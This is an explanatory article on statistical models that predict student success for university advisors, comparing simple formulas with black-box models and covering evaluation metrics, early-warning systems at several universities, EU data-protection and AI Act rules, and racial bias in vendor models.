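# Black-box predictive models of student success in university advising: accuracy, explainability and advisors' trust

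## What are student success models, and what do advisors do with them?

A student success model is a statistical model that estimates how likely a student is to pass a course, stay enrolled or graduate. Universities fit these models to the records of past students, whose outcomes they know, and then apply them to current students. The estimate usually goes to an advisor, meaning a staff member or professor who helps students choose courses, plan their studies and deal with difficulties. It may appear on the advisor's screen as a percentage, a coloured light or a name on a list. An estimate of how likely a student is to fail or leave is called a risk score, though some tools show the chance of success instead. Software that flags at-risk students early enough for someone to act is called an early-warning system.

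Some of these models are short formulas that anyone can check with a calculator. Others are black boxes, which means an advisor cannot see how the model gets from a student's record to a prediction, either because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The difference matters in advising because an advisor has to decide whether to believe a risk score, and then what to do about it.

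### The advising meeting and the two uses of a prediction

Advising varies a good deal between universities. *LADA*, a study of a dashboard for advisors, describes two examples. In the engineering faculty of a European university, the advisors are engineers or scientists with extra training in coaching, and they know the first-year courses and the regulations well. At a Latin American university, each professor advises 20 to 30 students in 15-minute sessions, four times a year. Students who are doing well have to attend two of the four sessions, while those with a low average or a recent failed course have to attend them all. Much of the talk is about which courses to take next semester, how heavy a load the student can carry and what to do about a failure. Professors send students with illness or family trouble to the university's well-being service.

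American caseloads are often much larger. In *Understanding the Impact of Data-Driven Tools on Advising Practice and Student Support*, Kyte, Atkins and colleagues (2023) studied a public university of 40,000 students where an advisor typically serves hundreds. For *Practitioner Perspectives on the Use of Predictive Analytics in Targeted Advising*, Klempin, Grant and Ramos (2018) analysed interviews with 58 staff members at nine public colleges. One administrator spoke of caseloads of 400 to 600. Meeting each of 600 students once for half an hour would take 300 hours, or about eight working weeks.

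One use of a prediction is to choose whom to contact. The same administrator wanted software to sort a caseload into students who were more at risk, less at risk and not at risk, so that advisors could spend their time where it would help most. Klempin and colleagues describe how the University of North Carolina at Greensboro did roughly this, with a model that used 80 variables to rank students and split them into ten levels of risk. Staff could rerun the model as often as weekly, and they contacted the students ranked most at risk.

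The other use is to inform a conversation that would happen anyway. An administrator in the same interviews imagined advising a mathematics major with a C+ in a course where past students had needed a B− to do well in the next one. The advice would be to take the next course at the time of day when the student is most alert, start tutoring in the first week and avoid a second hard class that semester. The dashboard described in *LADA* updates the student's estimated chance of success as the advisor adds courses to the plan or removes them. It finds a group of similar past students, and if 8 out of 10 of them passed every course they had booked, it shows 80%.

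### What counts as success

In that dashboard, "success" means passing the chosen courses, but other tools define it differently. *Selling Student Success* (Vasquez, Gándara and colleagues, 2026), a study of the companies that sell these tools, lists passing a course, persistence (staying enrolled) and graduation as the common measures. The same student can do well on one measure and badly on another, for example by passing every course but leaving for lack of money, or by failing two courses but still graduating a year late.

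An advisor quoted by Klempin and colleagues could not understand why the software marked a student with a 3.9 grade average (out of 4) as at high risk of not graduating, while another student with a 2.1 was marked as low risk. Grades and graduation are different outcomes, and the advisor had no way to tell whether the model was bad or had correctly picked up something other than grades. The choice of outcome can also be plainly wrong for a college. A staff member at a community college, a two-year institution from which many students move on to a university, complained that the vendor's model counted leaving after the first year as failure, even though some of those students had transferred as they had always planned.

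### From a student's record to a risk score

The inputs to a model are its features: a grade, a test score, the number of credits taken. Logistic regression, the standard simple model for a yes-or-no outcome, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each $x$ is a feature, each $b$ is a weight, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. The fraction converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a negative total gives less. A computer searches for the weights that best fit what happened to past students.

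In a hypothetical example, a model estimates the risk that a student will leave before the second year. The student studies part-time, has a first-term grade average of 2.5 and has failed one course.

| Term | Student's value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | 1.0 |
| First-term grade average | 2.5 | −1.2 | −3.0 |
| Failed courses | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Part-time (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
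| Total ($z$) | | | −0.7 |

The risk score is 1 / (1 + $e^{0.7}$), or 33%. To see how much the failed course matters, an advisor can take out its 0.8, which lowers the total to −1.5 and the risk to 18%. For every student, each failed course multiplies the odds of leaving by about 2.2 ($e^{0.8}$). Past students who failed a course left more often than otherwise similar students who passed, but the failure may not have caused them to leave, so a retake wouldn't necessarily keep this student enrolled.

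A random forest has no such table. It consists of several hundred decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions (is the grade average below 2.3? has the student failed mathematics?) that ends in an estimate. The software builds each tree from a different random sample of students, considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split, and then averages the trees' estimates. A person can read any single tree, but the forest's 33% is an average over perhaps 500 paths. The failed course appears in some of those paths and not in others, at different depths and alongside different questions, so its effect depends on the student's other features and has no single weight.

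Gradient-boosted trees are also a large collection of trees, but the software builds them in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree from the middle of the sequence predicts only those remaining errors, so its output means little on its own. A neural network computes many weighted sums of the features, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and feeds the results into further weighted sums, layer after layer. The intermediate values rarely correspond to anything an advisor has a name for.

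Interpretability is a matter of degree. Most readers could follow a decision tree with four branches but not a logistic regression with 800 features. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a spectrum of interpretability and cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Later sections cover additive models, which still sum the features' contributions but let each one follow a curve, and methods that explain a black-box prediction after it is made.

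### Complexity and secrecy

Rudin calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses the same definition. This definition covers two different problems. The three-feature model above is simple enough to fit on an index card, but if a company sold it without disclosing the weights, no advisor using it could see how it works. A neural network is too complicated to understand even when its code and weights are published.

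Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A contract can require a vendor to disclose a secret model, and the law can compel disclosure in part. Vasquez and colleagues mention a freedom-of-information request which revealed that the models of one vendor, EAB, often include age, gender, race, academic records and test scores, though not how much weight each feature carries. Such requests would not make a model built from 500 decision trees easier to follow.

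*How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in machine learning, identifies technical illiteracy as another source of opacity. Even the table above is opaque to someone who has never seen such a formula and gets no training. Advisors may be unable to tell which cause applies. The advisor with the 3.9 student saw the word "high" and did not know what had gone into it, and it would have looked the same whether the formula was undisclosed, unreadable, or simple but unexplained.

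### How good is a prediction?

Suppose a university has 1,000 first-year students, of whom 200 will leave. A model flags 250 students, and 120 of those do leave.

| | Left | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 130 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 670 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged students who leave (120 of 250, or 48%). The other 130 are false alarms. Recall is the share of leavers whom the model flags (120 of 200, or 60%). Accuracy is the share of all students whom the model classifies correctly, counting both the leavers it flags and the stayers it doesn't (790 of 1,000, or 79%).

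The model's 79% accuracy is slightly lower than the 80% achieved by predicting that everybody stays, which is right for 800 students but identifies none of those who leave. The model is still clearly useful, because an advising office that phoned 250 students at random would reach about 50 who would later leave, while phoning the 250 on the model's list would reach 120. Accuracy is a poor guide when one outcome is much more common than the other, as is usual with dropout, and a figure like 79% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of students stayed.

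Precision and recall depend on the score above which the university flags a student. If it flags fewer students, precision usually rises and recall falls. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on this threshold because it measures only how well the model ranks students. It is the probability that a randomly chosen student who leaves has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who stays, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. If the model in the example produced only "flagged" or "not flagged", its AUC would be 0.72. A model with finer scores could have a higher or lower AUC, depending on how well it ranks the students within each of those two groups.

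A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often students leave, so that about 30 in 100 students with a score of 30% do. Here 48% of the flagged students left, so their scores should average about 48%. If they averaged 75%, the model's scores would be too high, but its precision, recall and AUC wouldn't show this, because those measures depend only on how the model ranks students and the cutoff for flagging them.

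The best measure depends on how the model is used. An office with time for 250 phone calls needs a good ranking of students, even if the percentages are exaggerated. An advisor who tells a student "your chance of passing these five courses is 40%" needs that percentage to be accurate.

### Trust and reliance

Trust here means an advisor's belief that a model's predictions are worth relying on. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire or an interview. Reliance is how far the advisor's decisions follow the model, so researchers have to measure it by looking at those decisions. Trust and reliance can differ. An advisor may praise a dashboard but never open it, while another who thinks the risk scores are worthless may still phone students in order of risk because the office hands out a list sorted that way.

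Over-reliance is following a model's prediction when it is wrong. In the example, the model is wrong about 210 students, of whom 130 are false alarms and 80 leave without having been flagged. Acting on the false alarms takes some time and may cause needless worry, but an advisor also over-relies by assuming that the 80 unflagged leavers are fine. The opposite error, ignoring the model when it is right, also means that some students miss out on help. Whether more trust or reliance is an improvement therefore depends on which predictions the advisor follows. Over-reliance is much easier to measure with flags or pass-fail predictions than with percentages, because if a student with a 33% risk stays, that doesn't show the prediction was wrong.

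### How widely colleges use these tools

Most American colleges now have some tool of this kind. The *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026) collected answers from 130 technology chiefs in March and April 2026 for the trade publication Inside Higher Ed. Of these, 54% said their institution uses predictive analytics to identify at-risk students early, and 55% said it does so to predict enrollment and retention. Only 26% reported using it for personalized advising and 21% for recommending courses or pathways, so choosing whom to contact looks like a much more common use. Another response, that the institution does not use it for student success at all, came from 17%. Early-alert systems were more common, at 72%, but they need not contain a statistical model, since an instructor can raise an alert by hand.

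These figures are rough because only 6% of the people invited took part, and the stated margin of error of 8 percentage points doesn't account for the chance that colleges keen on data were more likely to respond. Vasquez and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which 89% of respondents reported using predictive analytics, but that survey covered predictive analytics in general, so the lower 2026 figures are not evidence of a decline.

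Administrators who work closer to students seem less satisfied with their institutions' use of data than technology chiefs do. Among the technology chiefs, 69% agreed at least somewhat that their institution uses data effectively to support student success. In a survey of 204 student success administrators, 35% called their institution highly effective at using such data to drive decisions, though the stricter wording must explain part of the gap (Flaherty, 2025, *2025 Survey of College and University Student Success Administrators*). The following year's survey of 271 respondents again found many institutions struggling to collect and use student data (Flaherty, 2026, *The Priority?*). Colleges are still building new systems. This fall, Austin Community College in Texas is rolling out the first version of an AI platform for identifying students' needs early to about 46,000 students (Bay,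 2026, *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success*).

Advisors also don't always use the tools their colleges have. Kyte and colleagues surveyed advisors before and after their university launched a dashboard that counts each student's risk factors, and of the 58 who answered both times, 33 said they used it. Newer features are less widely used. Tyton Partners' *Career Readiness and Financial Pressures at the Forefront of Student Support* (2025), which draws on more than 3,000 students, advisors, faculty and administrators at over 825 US institutions, reports that 3% of frontline staff use the AI features in their advising software. Common reasons for not using them included distrust, a lack of training and software that works poorly with a college's other systems.

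## Why have most early-warning models been simple and explainable?

Most early-warning systems that universities built between about 2007 and 2017 used a short formula, hand-written rules or a count of past students' outcomes. Published accounts of four of these systems, from Purdue, Marist, Michigan and KU Leuven, describe how they worked and sometimes why their designers kept them simple.

### How the first systems worked

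Purdue University in Indiana began piloting Course Signals in 2007. The system grew out of John Campbell's doctoral dissertation there, according to *Early Alert of Academically At-Risk Students* (Jayaprakash, Moody and colleagues, 2014). Campbell applied logistic regression to student demographics and to records of how students used Blackboard, the university's online course platform. The finished system combined a student's grades so far in the course, effort (measured by Blackboard activity), academic history and personal characteristics in a weighted formula. It showed the result as a red, yellow or green light, and the instructor could then email the student advice.

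Matthew Pistilli, Kimberly Arnold and Matthew Bethune described the system in EDUCAUSE Review in 2012. They listed its inputs but not their weights, so an instructor knew roughly what a red light was based on but could not have recalculated it.

The same article reported that 87% of students who had taken at least one Signals course were still at Purdue after four years, against 69% of those who had taken none. In 2013 critics including Mike Caulfield and Alfred Essa pointed out that this comparison is partly circular, because students who leave after one semester have had little chance to take a Signals course and so are overrepresented in the group that took none. The figures therefore don't show that the lights kept anyone enrolled, but they helped make Purdue's approach influential. Jayaprakash and colleagues wrote that they had built on the success of Course Signals, and started from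 the same approach as Campbell. Some later systems were probably simple partly because they copied a simple one.

The Open Academic Analytics Initiative at Marist College in New York State set out to build an open-source warning system that other colleges could adopt. The system used demographic data, school test scores, activity in the college's course platform and marks recorded so far to predict whether a student would finish a course with less than a C. The team trained its models on 9,938 records, each covering one student in one course, from two semesters, and tested them on 5,212 records from the following semester.

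They compared logistic regression, a single decision tree, naive Bayes (which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were unrelated) and a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups of students). Only about 7% of the records ended in a grade below C, so the team rebalanced the training data by repeating some at-risk records and dropping some of the others until the two groups were about equal in size.

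Logistic regression did best overall. It flagged over 84% of the at-risk records and raised false alarms on under 13% of the rest. At those rates, in 1,000 course enrolments with 70 poor grades, it would correctly flag about 59, miss 11 and raise 121 false alarms. About one flag in three would be right, which matches the reported precision.

Logistic regression predicted best of the four models compared at Marist, and the support vector machine came close. The decision tree found fewer at-risk students, and its results shifted as the rebalanced training set grew, because small changes in the data can produce a radically different tree. The authors praised decision trees for readability because the prediction "is not the result of a black box" and described support vector machines as closer to one, but they ranked the models on predictive performance. The comparison did not include a random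 forest, which averages many trees and so reduces much of a single tree's instability.

Student Explorer, at the University of Michigan, used fixed rules rather than a fitted model. A group led by Stephanie Teasley and Steven Lonn created it in 2011, according to the University of Michigan's *Student Success Viewer introduced as new iteration of groundbreaking Student Explorer Tool* (2023). For each course, the rules compared a student's grade so far and number of visits to the course website with those of classmates. The result was a color paired with an action for the advisor: green ("encourage"), yellow ("explore") or red ("engage").

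An advisor who doubted a student's colour rating could check the data behind it. The University of Michigan's *Student Explorer helps advisors target at-risk students* (2019) describes three displays: the student's score beside the class average, weekly site visits as a percentile, and a list of assignments. Before the tool, advisors learned how a student had done in a course only when final grades came out. The university retired Student Explorer in December 2023. Its successor, the Student Success Viewer, also shows current grades, activity and assignments.

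KU Leuven, a Belgian university, also left the risk score out of its dashboard, LISSA ("Learning dashboard for Insights and Support during Study Advice"). *LADA*, which presents a dashboard that does make predictions, notes that LISSA "does not use predictive algorithms". De Laet, Charleer and colleagues (2017) describe a screen showing the student's grades, where those grades fall among classmates' grades, and how many years past students with similar results needed to finish the degree. Advisors in science and engineering used LISSA in meetings with first-year students after the January 2017 exams.

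MyScores, a related dashboard for students, needs little calculation. Broos, Verbert and colleagues (2017), in *Small data as a conversation starter for learning analytics*, explain that it starts from the share of credits a student has passed. For engineering science, it sorts students into three groups by that share (0–30%, 30–70% and 70–100%). A student who has passed 18 of 30 credits, or 60%, belongs to the middle group. The dashboard then shows how many earlier students in that group finished in three years, in four, in five or more, or dropped out.

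Anyone can check such a count, and it is arguably a prediction even if it isn't called one. But it is coarse, because a student who passed 35% of the credits and one who passed 65% see the same history.

### Small datasets and small budgets

One common explanation for the models' simplicity is that universities have little data, mostly tables of grades, credits and test scores. A model with many parameters can fit chance patterns in a small dataset and then predict poorly for new students. At Marist, about 700 of the training records came from students who got less than a C. The team also dropped features with too many missing values, including forum posts and assignment submissions, which were often missing because most instructors there didn't use those tools.

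Researchers at KU Leuven chose small data deliberately. Broos and colleagues argued that universities should start with data they already held, so that they could quickly learn what students and staff wanted. They did not want to abandon big data, but they expected it to take time to prove valuable enough to justify collecting so much personal information. They pointed to inBloom, an American project for managing school pupils' data, which shut down after parents and privacy advocates objected. A later dashboard from the same university, for people about to start a degree, used scores from an entry test. *Multi-institutional Positioning Test Feedback Dashboard for Aspiring Students* (Broos, Verbert and colleagues, 2018) lists the wide availability of such data and the limited privacy concerns as advantages.

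This explains why KU Leuven used few features. It explains less well why others chose logistic regression, since 10,000 records are enough to train a random forest. Universities had also tried more complex methods before Course Signals existed. In 2002, according to Jayaprakash and colleagues, students in a data-mining class at the University of Alabama fitted neural networks, decision trees and logistic regressions to the records of three years of freshmen. The idea that Purdue or Marist had too little data for a complex model is a fairly weak inference.

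The argument from cost has a similar weakness, because the free software used at Marist included all four methods in the comparison, so logistic regression saved no licence fee. The projects did keep costs down in other ways. Campus Technology's *Purdue University* (2011) reports that Course Signals used course and student-record systems the university already had. Campus Technology's *Marist College Deploys Analytics for Retention* (2014) reports that Marist's initiative used open-source software and was supported by a $250,000 grant.

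Most of the difficulty was in assembling the data and acting on the predictions, rather than in building the model. At Purdue, different offices owned different data, and combining it took well over a year. Instructors then had to find time to act on the lights. EDUCAUSE Review reports an average of 2.3 rounds of messages to students per course, while the more successful courses averaged between 4.8 and 6.2.

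Even a dashboard without a predictive model can be slow to install. In *Transferring learning dashboards to new contexts*, De Laet, Broos and colleagues describe how TU Delft, a Dutch university, planned to try two of KU Leuven's student dashboards with 700 to 800 first-year students. Connecting the first to TU Delft's existing systems took longer than expected, which delayed both. A black-box model would have added some testing and maintenance work, but no published costs show that this was what deterred universities.

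### Explaining a prediction to a student

The need to explain a prediction to a student is better documented. Purdue's team listed this as a challenge and made a video of just over two minutes about how the formula worked. So even a weighted formula needed explaining, though students can't learn from a general video why their own light is red.

*Learning analytics dashboards to support adviser-student dialogue* (2018) describes KU Leuven's LISSA dashboard as a way to start a discussion between advisor and student from facts. It uses grades, which any institution has, and the advisor and student add what the grades leave out, such as illness or a bad choice of programme. A grade of 7 out of 20 is easier to discuss than a risk score because both people know where it came from.

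Advisors at KU Leuven also helped write the text students saw. For the entry-test dashboard, they could preview the screen as an invented student with strong or weak results and edit the text for each case. In the student dashboards that De Laet and colleagues describe, advisors asked for a lot of explanation around the charts to prevent misreading. This added so much text that the screens partly lost the quick overview a dashboard is supposed to give.

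The same advisors objected to the phrase "chances of success" because they thought it made studying sound like a game of chance, when students can change how they study. Their objection is sometimes a good reason to leave out a percentage, but it has little to do with black boxes. It would apply just as much to a logistic regression with three features, which also produces a percentage.

Advisors also want to check a model's reasoning. One advisor interviewed by Klempin and colleagues, for example, could not understand why a student with a 3.9 average was labelled high-risk. Student Explorer, whose designers worked closely with advisors, let them compare each colour with the underlying grades and activity. But advisors' wishes do not explain well why Course Signals and the Marist initiative used simple models, because both sent their warnings to course instructors. Any claim that either team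 chose logistic regression to satisfy advisors is a guess.

### What European law requires

Data-protection law does little to explain why American models have been simple and explainable. FERPA, the main US law on student records, lets students inspect their records and request corrections, but doesn't require a college to explain a predictive model. KU Leuven had to consider European law, and Broos and colleagues cite the proportionality principle, under which the data a university collects should serve a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary for it, and be worth the loss of privacy. This is a reason to use less data, but not to choose an explainable model, since a neural network can also run on six exam grades.

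Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include explicit consent, which brings safeguards such as the right to human intervention. Under Articles 13 to 15, organisations that make such decisions must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

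Much advising probably falls outside these rules. An advisor who looks at a risk score, talks to the student and then decides for themselves has not made a solely automated decision. An extra phone call offering help is also unlikely to count as a significant effect. The university must still meet the GDPR's general duties, such as having a lawful basis for using the data and telling students that it uses them.

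A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a human signs it off, though. In the *SCHUFA* case, decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a loan after a German credit agency produced a score. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. A university might face the same argument if staff almost always followed a score when deciding who could re-enrol. This is an inference from a case about credit, but it would make staff's actual reliance on the score matter more than the advisor's formal role.

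The Court said more about explanations in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result, a form of counterfactual explanation, may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

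These rulings don't ban black-box models. A university could use one and still meet the duty if it could explain accurately and clearly how the student's data had affected the result, though this is much easier with a simple model. Even a logistic regression isn't automatically sufficient, since many students could not read its table of weights unaided.

The EU AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of education uses covers AI intended to:

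- decide admission or assign people to institutions
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assess the level of education a person will receive or be able to access
- detect cheating during tests

The list doesn't mention dropout prediction, so a risk score that only helps an office decide whom to phone seems to fall outside it. Lawyers could argue about scores that evaluate a student's progress and steer what they study next. The argument for including a tool is stronger if it decides which level of course or programme a student may enter. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare a human assessment, but it doesn't exempt systems that profile people, which includes predicting an individual student's performance from personal data.

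The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to make their output interpretable enough for users to apply it properly, and to allow for human oversight. These requirements were due to apply to the listed education uses from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year moved the date to 2 December 2027. With some exceptions, the Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

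The AI Act may give universities a new reason to prefer very simple tools. Under its recitals, the definition of an AI system should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Student Explorer's colours and LISSA's charts would probably be excluded. A logistic regression is harder to exclude because a computer learns its weights from data. But neither the GDPR nor the AI Act applied when the four systems were designed, so these laws can't explain the original choices.

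### Secret formulas and complex models

Simple models have not always been explainable in practice. Course Signals' developers published the system's inputs but not their weights, and the software company Ellucian later sold the system. Researchers who later examined an advising trial at Georgia State University could not obtain its risk model.

Such secrecy can hide a model's use of race. For *Major Universities Are Using Race as a "High Impact Predictor" of Student Success*, published by the American news organisation The Markup in March 2021, the reporter Todd Feathers used public-records requests to obtain documents about the risk models in EAB's advising platform, Navigate. At least four of the seven universities that supplied them used race as a feature, and two of those four described it as a "high impact predictor". At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the model labelled Black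 women as high risk 2.8 times as often as white women, and Black men 3.9 times as often as white men.

Those ratios alone don't show that the labels were inaccurate, because the share of students who leave can also differ between groups. The use of race is a separate problem, because two students with identical academic records can get different scores if one is Black and the other white. If the model had been a logistic regression with a published table of weights, an advisor could have seen race in the table and asked about it.

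Later that month Texas A&M University, one of the universities in the investigation, said it would drop race from its risk models. Race then no longer directly affects a score, but the gap between groups may not disappear. Other features, such as school grades or financial need, can carry some of the same information, so a university has to compare scores from before and after the change to know how much the gap has changed.

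Research on student prediction has long included more complex methods. Jayaprakash and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which Minaei-Bidgoli and Punch combined several classifiers to predict final grades from students' online activity. Much recent research uses random forests and gradient-boosted trees. The dashboards that students see have changed more slowly. In *Effectiveness of a Learning Analytics Dashboard for Increasing Student Engagement Levels*, Ramaswami, Susnjak and Mathrani (2023) wrote that most existing dashboards offered simple descriptions of online behaviour, and that the few that made predictions could not explain how the model had produced its prediction for a given student.

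Some universities now use machine learning for advising and add explanations afterwards. *Actionable Analytics the Ethical Way* (Fiorini, Samala and colleagues, Association for Institutional Research, February 2026) describes how Indiana University's Indianapolis campus does this. The first predictions use information available before the semester, such as academic preparation, financial aid and course registration. Every two weeks during the semester, the university updates them with activity in the course platform, assessment results, dropped courses and instructors' reports. Advisors receive a list of students in order of priority.

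To explain the predictions, the team uses Shapley plots, which estimate how far each feature raises or lowers a model's output. It also checks the models for bias before deployment, using a measure called equal opportunity difference. This compares the model's recall in two groups:

$$\text{EOD} = \text{recall}_{\text{minority}} - \text{recall}_{\text{majority}}$$

Suppose a model flags 60% of the minority students who will struggle and 70% of the majority students who will. The difference in recall is −0.10, so the model misses ten more of every hundred struggling students in the minority group than in the majority group. The team applies corrections if the difference is too far from zero. Even if it were zero, one group could still get far more false alarms, because recall counts only the students who do struggle.

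Fiorini and colleagues tell advisors that the absence of a flag is not evidence that a student is fine. It is hard to judge how well their models perform, because the article gives no accuracy or bias results and its Shapley charts are AI-generated examples. The article also doesn't name the algorithm, though its reference list includes software for explaining XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program.

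The team found that instructors' reports submitted by the end of week three strongly predicted final grades, but the university had required reports only by week six. The provost moved the deadline for lower-level courses to the start of week four, so advisors now hear about more struggling students earlier in the semester.

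## How much accuracy do black-box models gain, and can interpretable ones match them?

A large study of community colleges in Virginia suggests that better data can matter more than the choice between a simple model and a black box. Indiana University's Indianapolis campus got better data for its model by moving the deadline for instructors' reports, without changing the algorithm.

### Six models on the same students

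In *Bringing Transparency to Predictive Analytics* (also described in *Education Next*, 2021), Bird, Castleman and colleagues fitted six models to the same records to see whether complex methods predict better than ones a college's own analysts could run. The records covered 331,254 students who entered Virginia's community colleges between 2007 and 2012. The models predicted whether each student would earn any college credential within six years, which only 34% did.

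Three of the models, ordinary least squares, logistic regression and Cox regression, were fairly simple. Ordinary least squares adds up weighted features, as logistic regression does, but uses the total directly as its prediction. Cox regression estimates how the chance of an event changes over time. The other three were a random forest, XGBoost (a form of gradient-boosted trees) and a recurrent neural network, which processes a student's terms in order. The last column of the table covers a typical college with 33,000 students.

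| Model | AUC | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.878 | 27,119 |
| Logistic regression | 0.882 | 123 more |
| Cox regression | 0.879 | about 85 fewer |
| Random forest | 0.889 | about 85 fewer |
| XGBoost | 0.902 | 681 more |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.896 | 287 more |

XGBoost gets 2.1 percentage points more students right than ordinary least squares, and 1.7 points more than logistic regression. Predicting that nobody graduates would be right for about 21,800 of the 33,000 students, and the simplest model is right for about 5,300 more. The random forest has a higher AUC than ordinary least squares but gets slightly fewer students right, which can happen because a better overall ranking doesn't guarantee better results at a particular cutoff.

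Changes to the data made a much bigger difference. Ordinary least squares had an AUC of 0.761 with basic features and each past student's full record. Most current students are partway through their studies, so the team then cut past records short at random points to match, which raised the AUC to 0.811. Adding more detailed features, such as grades term by term, the difficulty of a student's courses and the trend in their results, raised it to 0.877. The total rise of 0.116 is almost five times the gain from replacing ordinary least squares with XGBoost.

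Complex models can still be useful. The team also got strong results from basic features by using a more sophisticated algorithm, so a college without the staff to build detailed features might gain more from XGBoost than the table indicates.

Education Next compares XGBoost's gain with the estimated $300,000 a year that a commercial prediction service costs, and puts the cost at $4,688 for each additional at-risk student correctly identified. The article doesn't show the calculation. Dividing $300,000 by all 681 students would give about $440, so the $4,688 figure seems to be based on only about 64 of them being at risk.

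Models with similar accuracy often disagreed about individual students. Of the tenth of students whom ordinary least squares ranked least likely to graduate, 86% were also in the bottom tenth under logistic regression. But XGBoost rated only 60% of the students who were high-risk under ordinary least squares as high-risk. Half of the students in the random forest's bottom tenth fell into a different tenth under the neural network. If a college with 33,000 students had time to phone only the 3,300 ranked lowest, switching between the random forest and the neural network would replace about 1,650 names on its call list.

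Two models can disagree this much and still have similar AUCs, presumably because most students near the bottom of either ranking fail to graduate. Flagging one future dropout instead of another changes whom advisors call but barely affects the AUC. An advisor therefore can't assume that two models that are both 82% accurate would flag the same students.

How much extra data helps also depends on whether the student is new. *Is Big Data Better?*, a later study of the same college system by Bird, Castleman and colleagues, predicted whether 226,784 students would get at least a C in their courses, using random forests and varying only the data. For returning students, administrative records such as past grades gave an AUC of 0.855, and adding activity in the online course platform raised it by only about 2%. For new students, who have no college grades yet, administrative records alone gave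 0.728, platform activity alone 0.775, and the two together 0.825.

### A larger gain at Ontario Tech

Weagant, Zhao and colleagues found a much bigger advantage for a black box in *AdVizor*, a paper on a dashboard that advisors at Ontario Tech University in Canada tried out in mock sessions. They compared three models on 92,633 records from 2003 to 2015, and counted a student as a success if the student completed the term without leaving the university, whether by choice or not.

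| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81.6% | 89.6% | 88.1% |
| Random forest | 89.8% | 91.7% | 96.6% |
| Neural network | 84.0% | 84.6% | 98.8% |

The forest scores 8.2 percentage points higher than logistic regression. But the precision and recall figures appear to measure how well the models identify students who succeed, while advisors mostly need to know how well the models identify students who leave. The paper doesn't report that, but it can be calculated with simple algebra.

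Let $s$ be the share of records that are successes, $A$ the accuracy, $P$ the precision and $R$ the recall. A model can make two kinds of error. It predicts withdrawal for some students who succeed, which accounts for $s(1-R)$ of all records. It also predicts success for some who leave, which accounts for $sR(1-P)/P$. Together these errors must equal $1-A$, so

$$s = \frac{1-A}{(1-R) + R(1-P)/P}$$

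For logistic regression this gives 0.184 / (0.119 + 0.102), or about 83%. The random forest's figures give 84% and the neural network's give 83%. This close agreement suggests that success is the positive class. A rule predicting success for everybody would then be right 83–84% of the time, more often than the logistic regression and about as often as the neural network.

The same algebra gives approximate results for every 1,000 records:

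| Model | Leavers caught | Leavers missed | False alarms | Withdrawal flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83 | 85 | 99 | 46% |
| Random forest | 87 | 73 | 29 | 75% |
| Neural network | 16 | 150 | 10 | about 60% |

The random forest identifies about 54% of leavers and the logistic regression about 50%, but rounding in the published figures could account for most of that difference. The forest's main advantage is far fewer false alarms. An office using it would contact 116 students to reach 87 leavers, compared with 182 to reach 83 using the regression. The neural network misses about nine leavers in ten, although it has the highest recall in the original table.

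The logistic regression's score below the 83% baseline suggests that something was wrong with the features or the fitting, because the model could have matched the baseline by giving every feature a weight of zero and relying on its constant. One possible cause is that the team recorded a 0 for every course a student hadn't taken. An F is normally also worth 0 on a grade-point scale, so the regression may have treated untaken courses much like failures. A forest can partly avoid this problem by combining splits on several courses.

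A model with a weight for every course at the university would also be hard for an advisor to read. The AdVizor comparison therefore doesn't show how a random forest would compare with a well-built interpretable model, only that it beat one poorly performing logistic regression.

### Explainable boosting machines

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the most common candidate for such a model in recent research on students. It is an additive model, so it sums the features' contributions as logistic regression does, but it learns a curve for each feature in place of a single weight. It also adds a small table for each of a few selected pairs of features:

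$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

$E[y]$ is the predicted probability, which $g$ converts to log-odds, as in logistic regression. $\beta_0$ is a constant, each $f_j$ is the curve for one feature, and each $f_{ij}$ is the interaction term for one selected pair of features.

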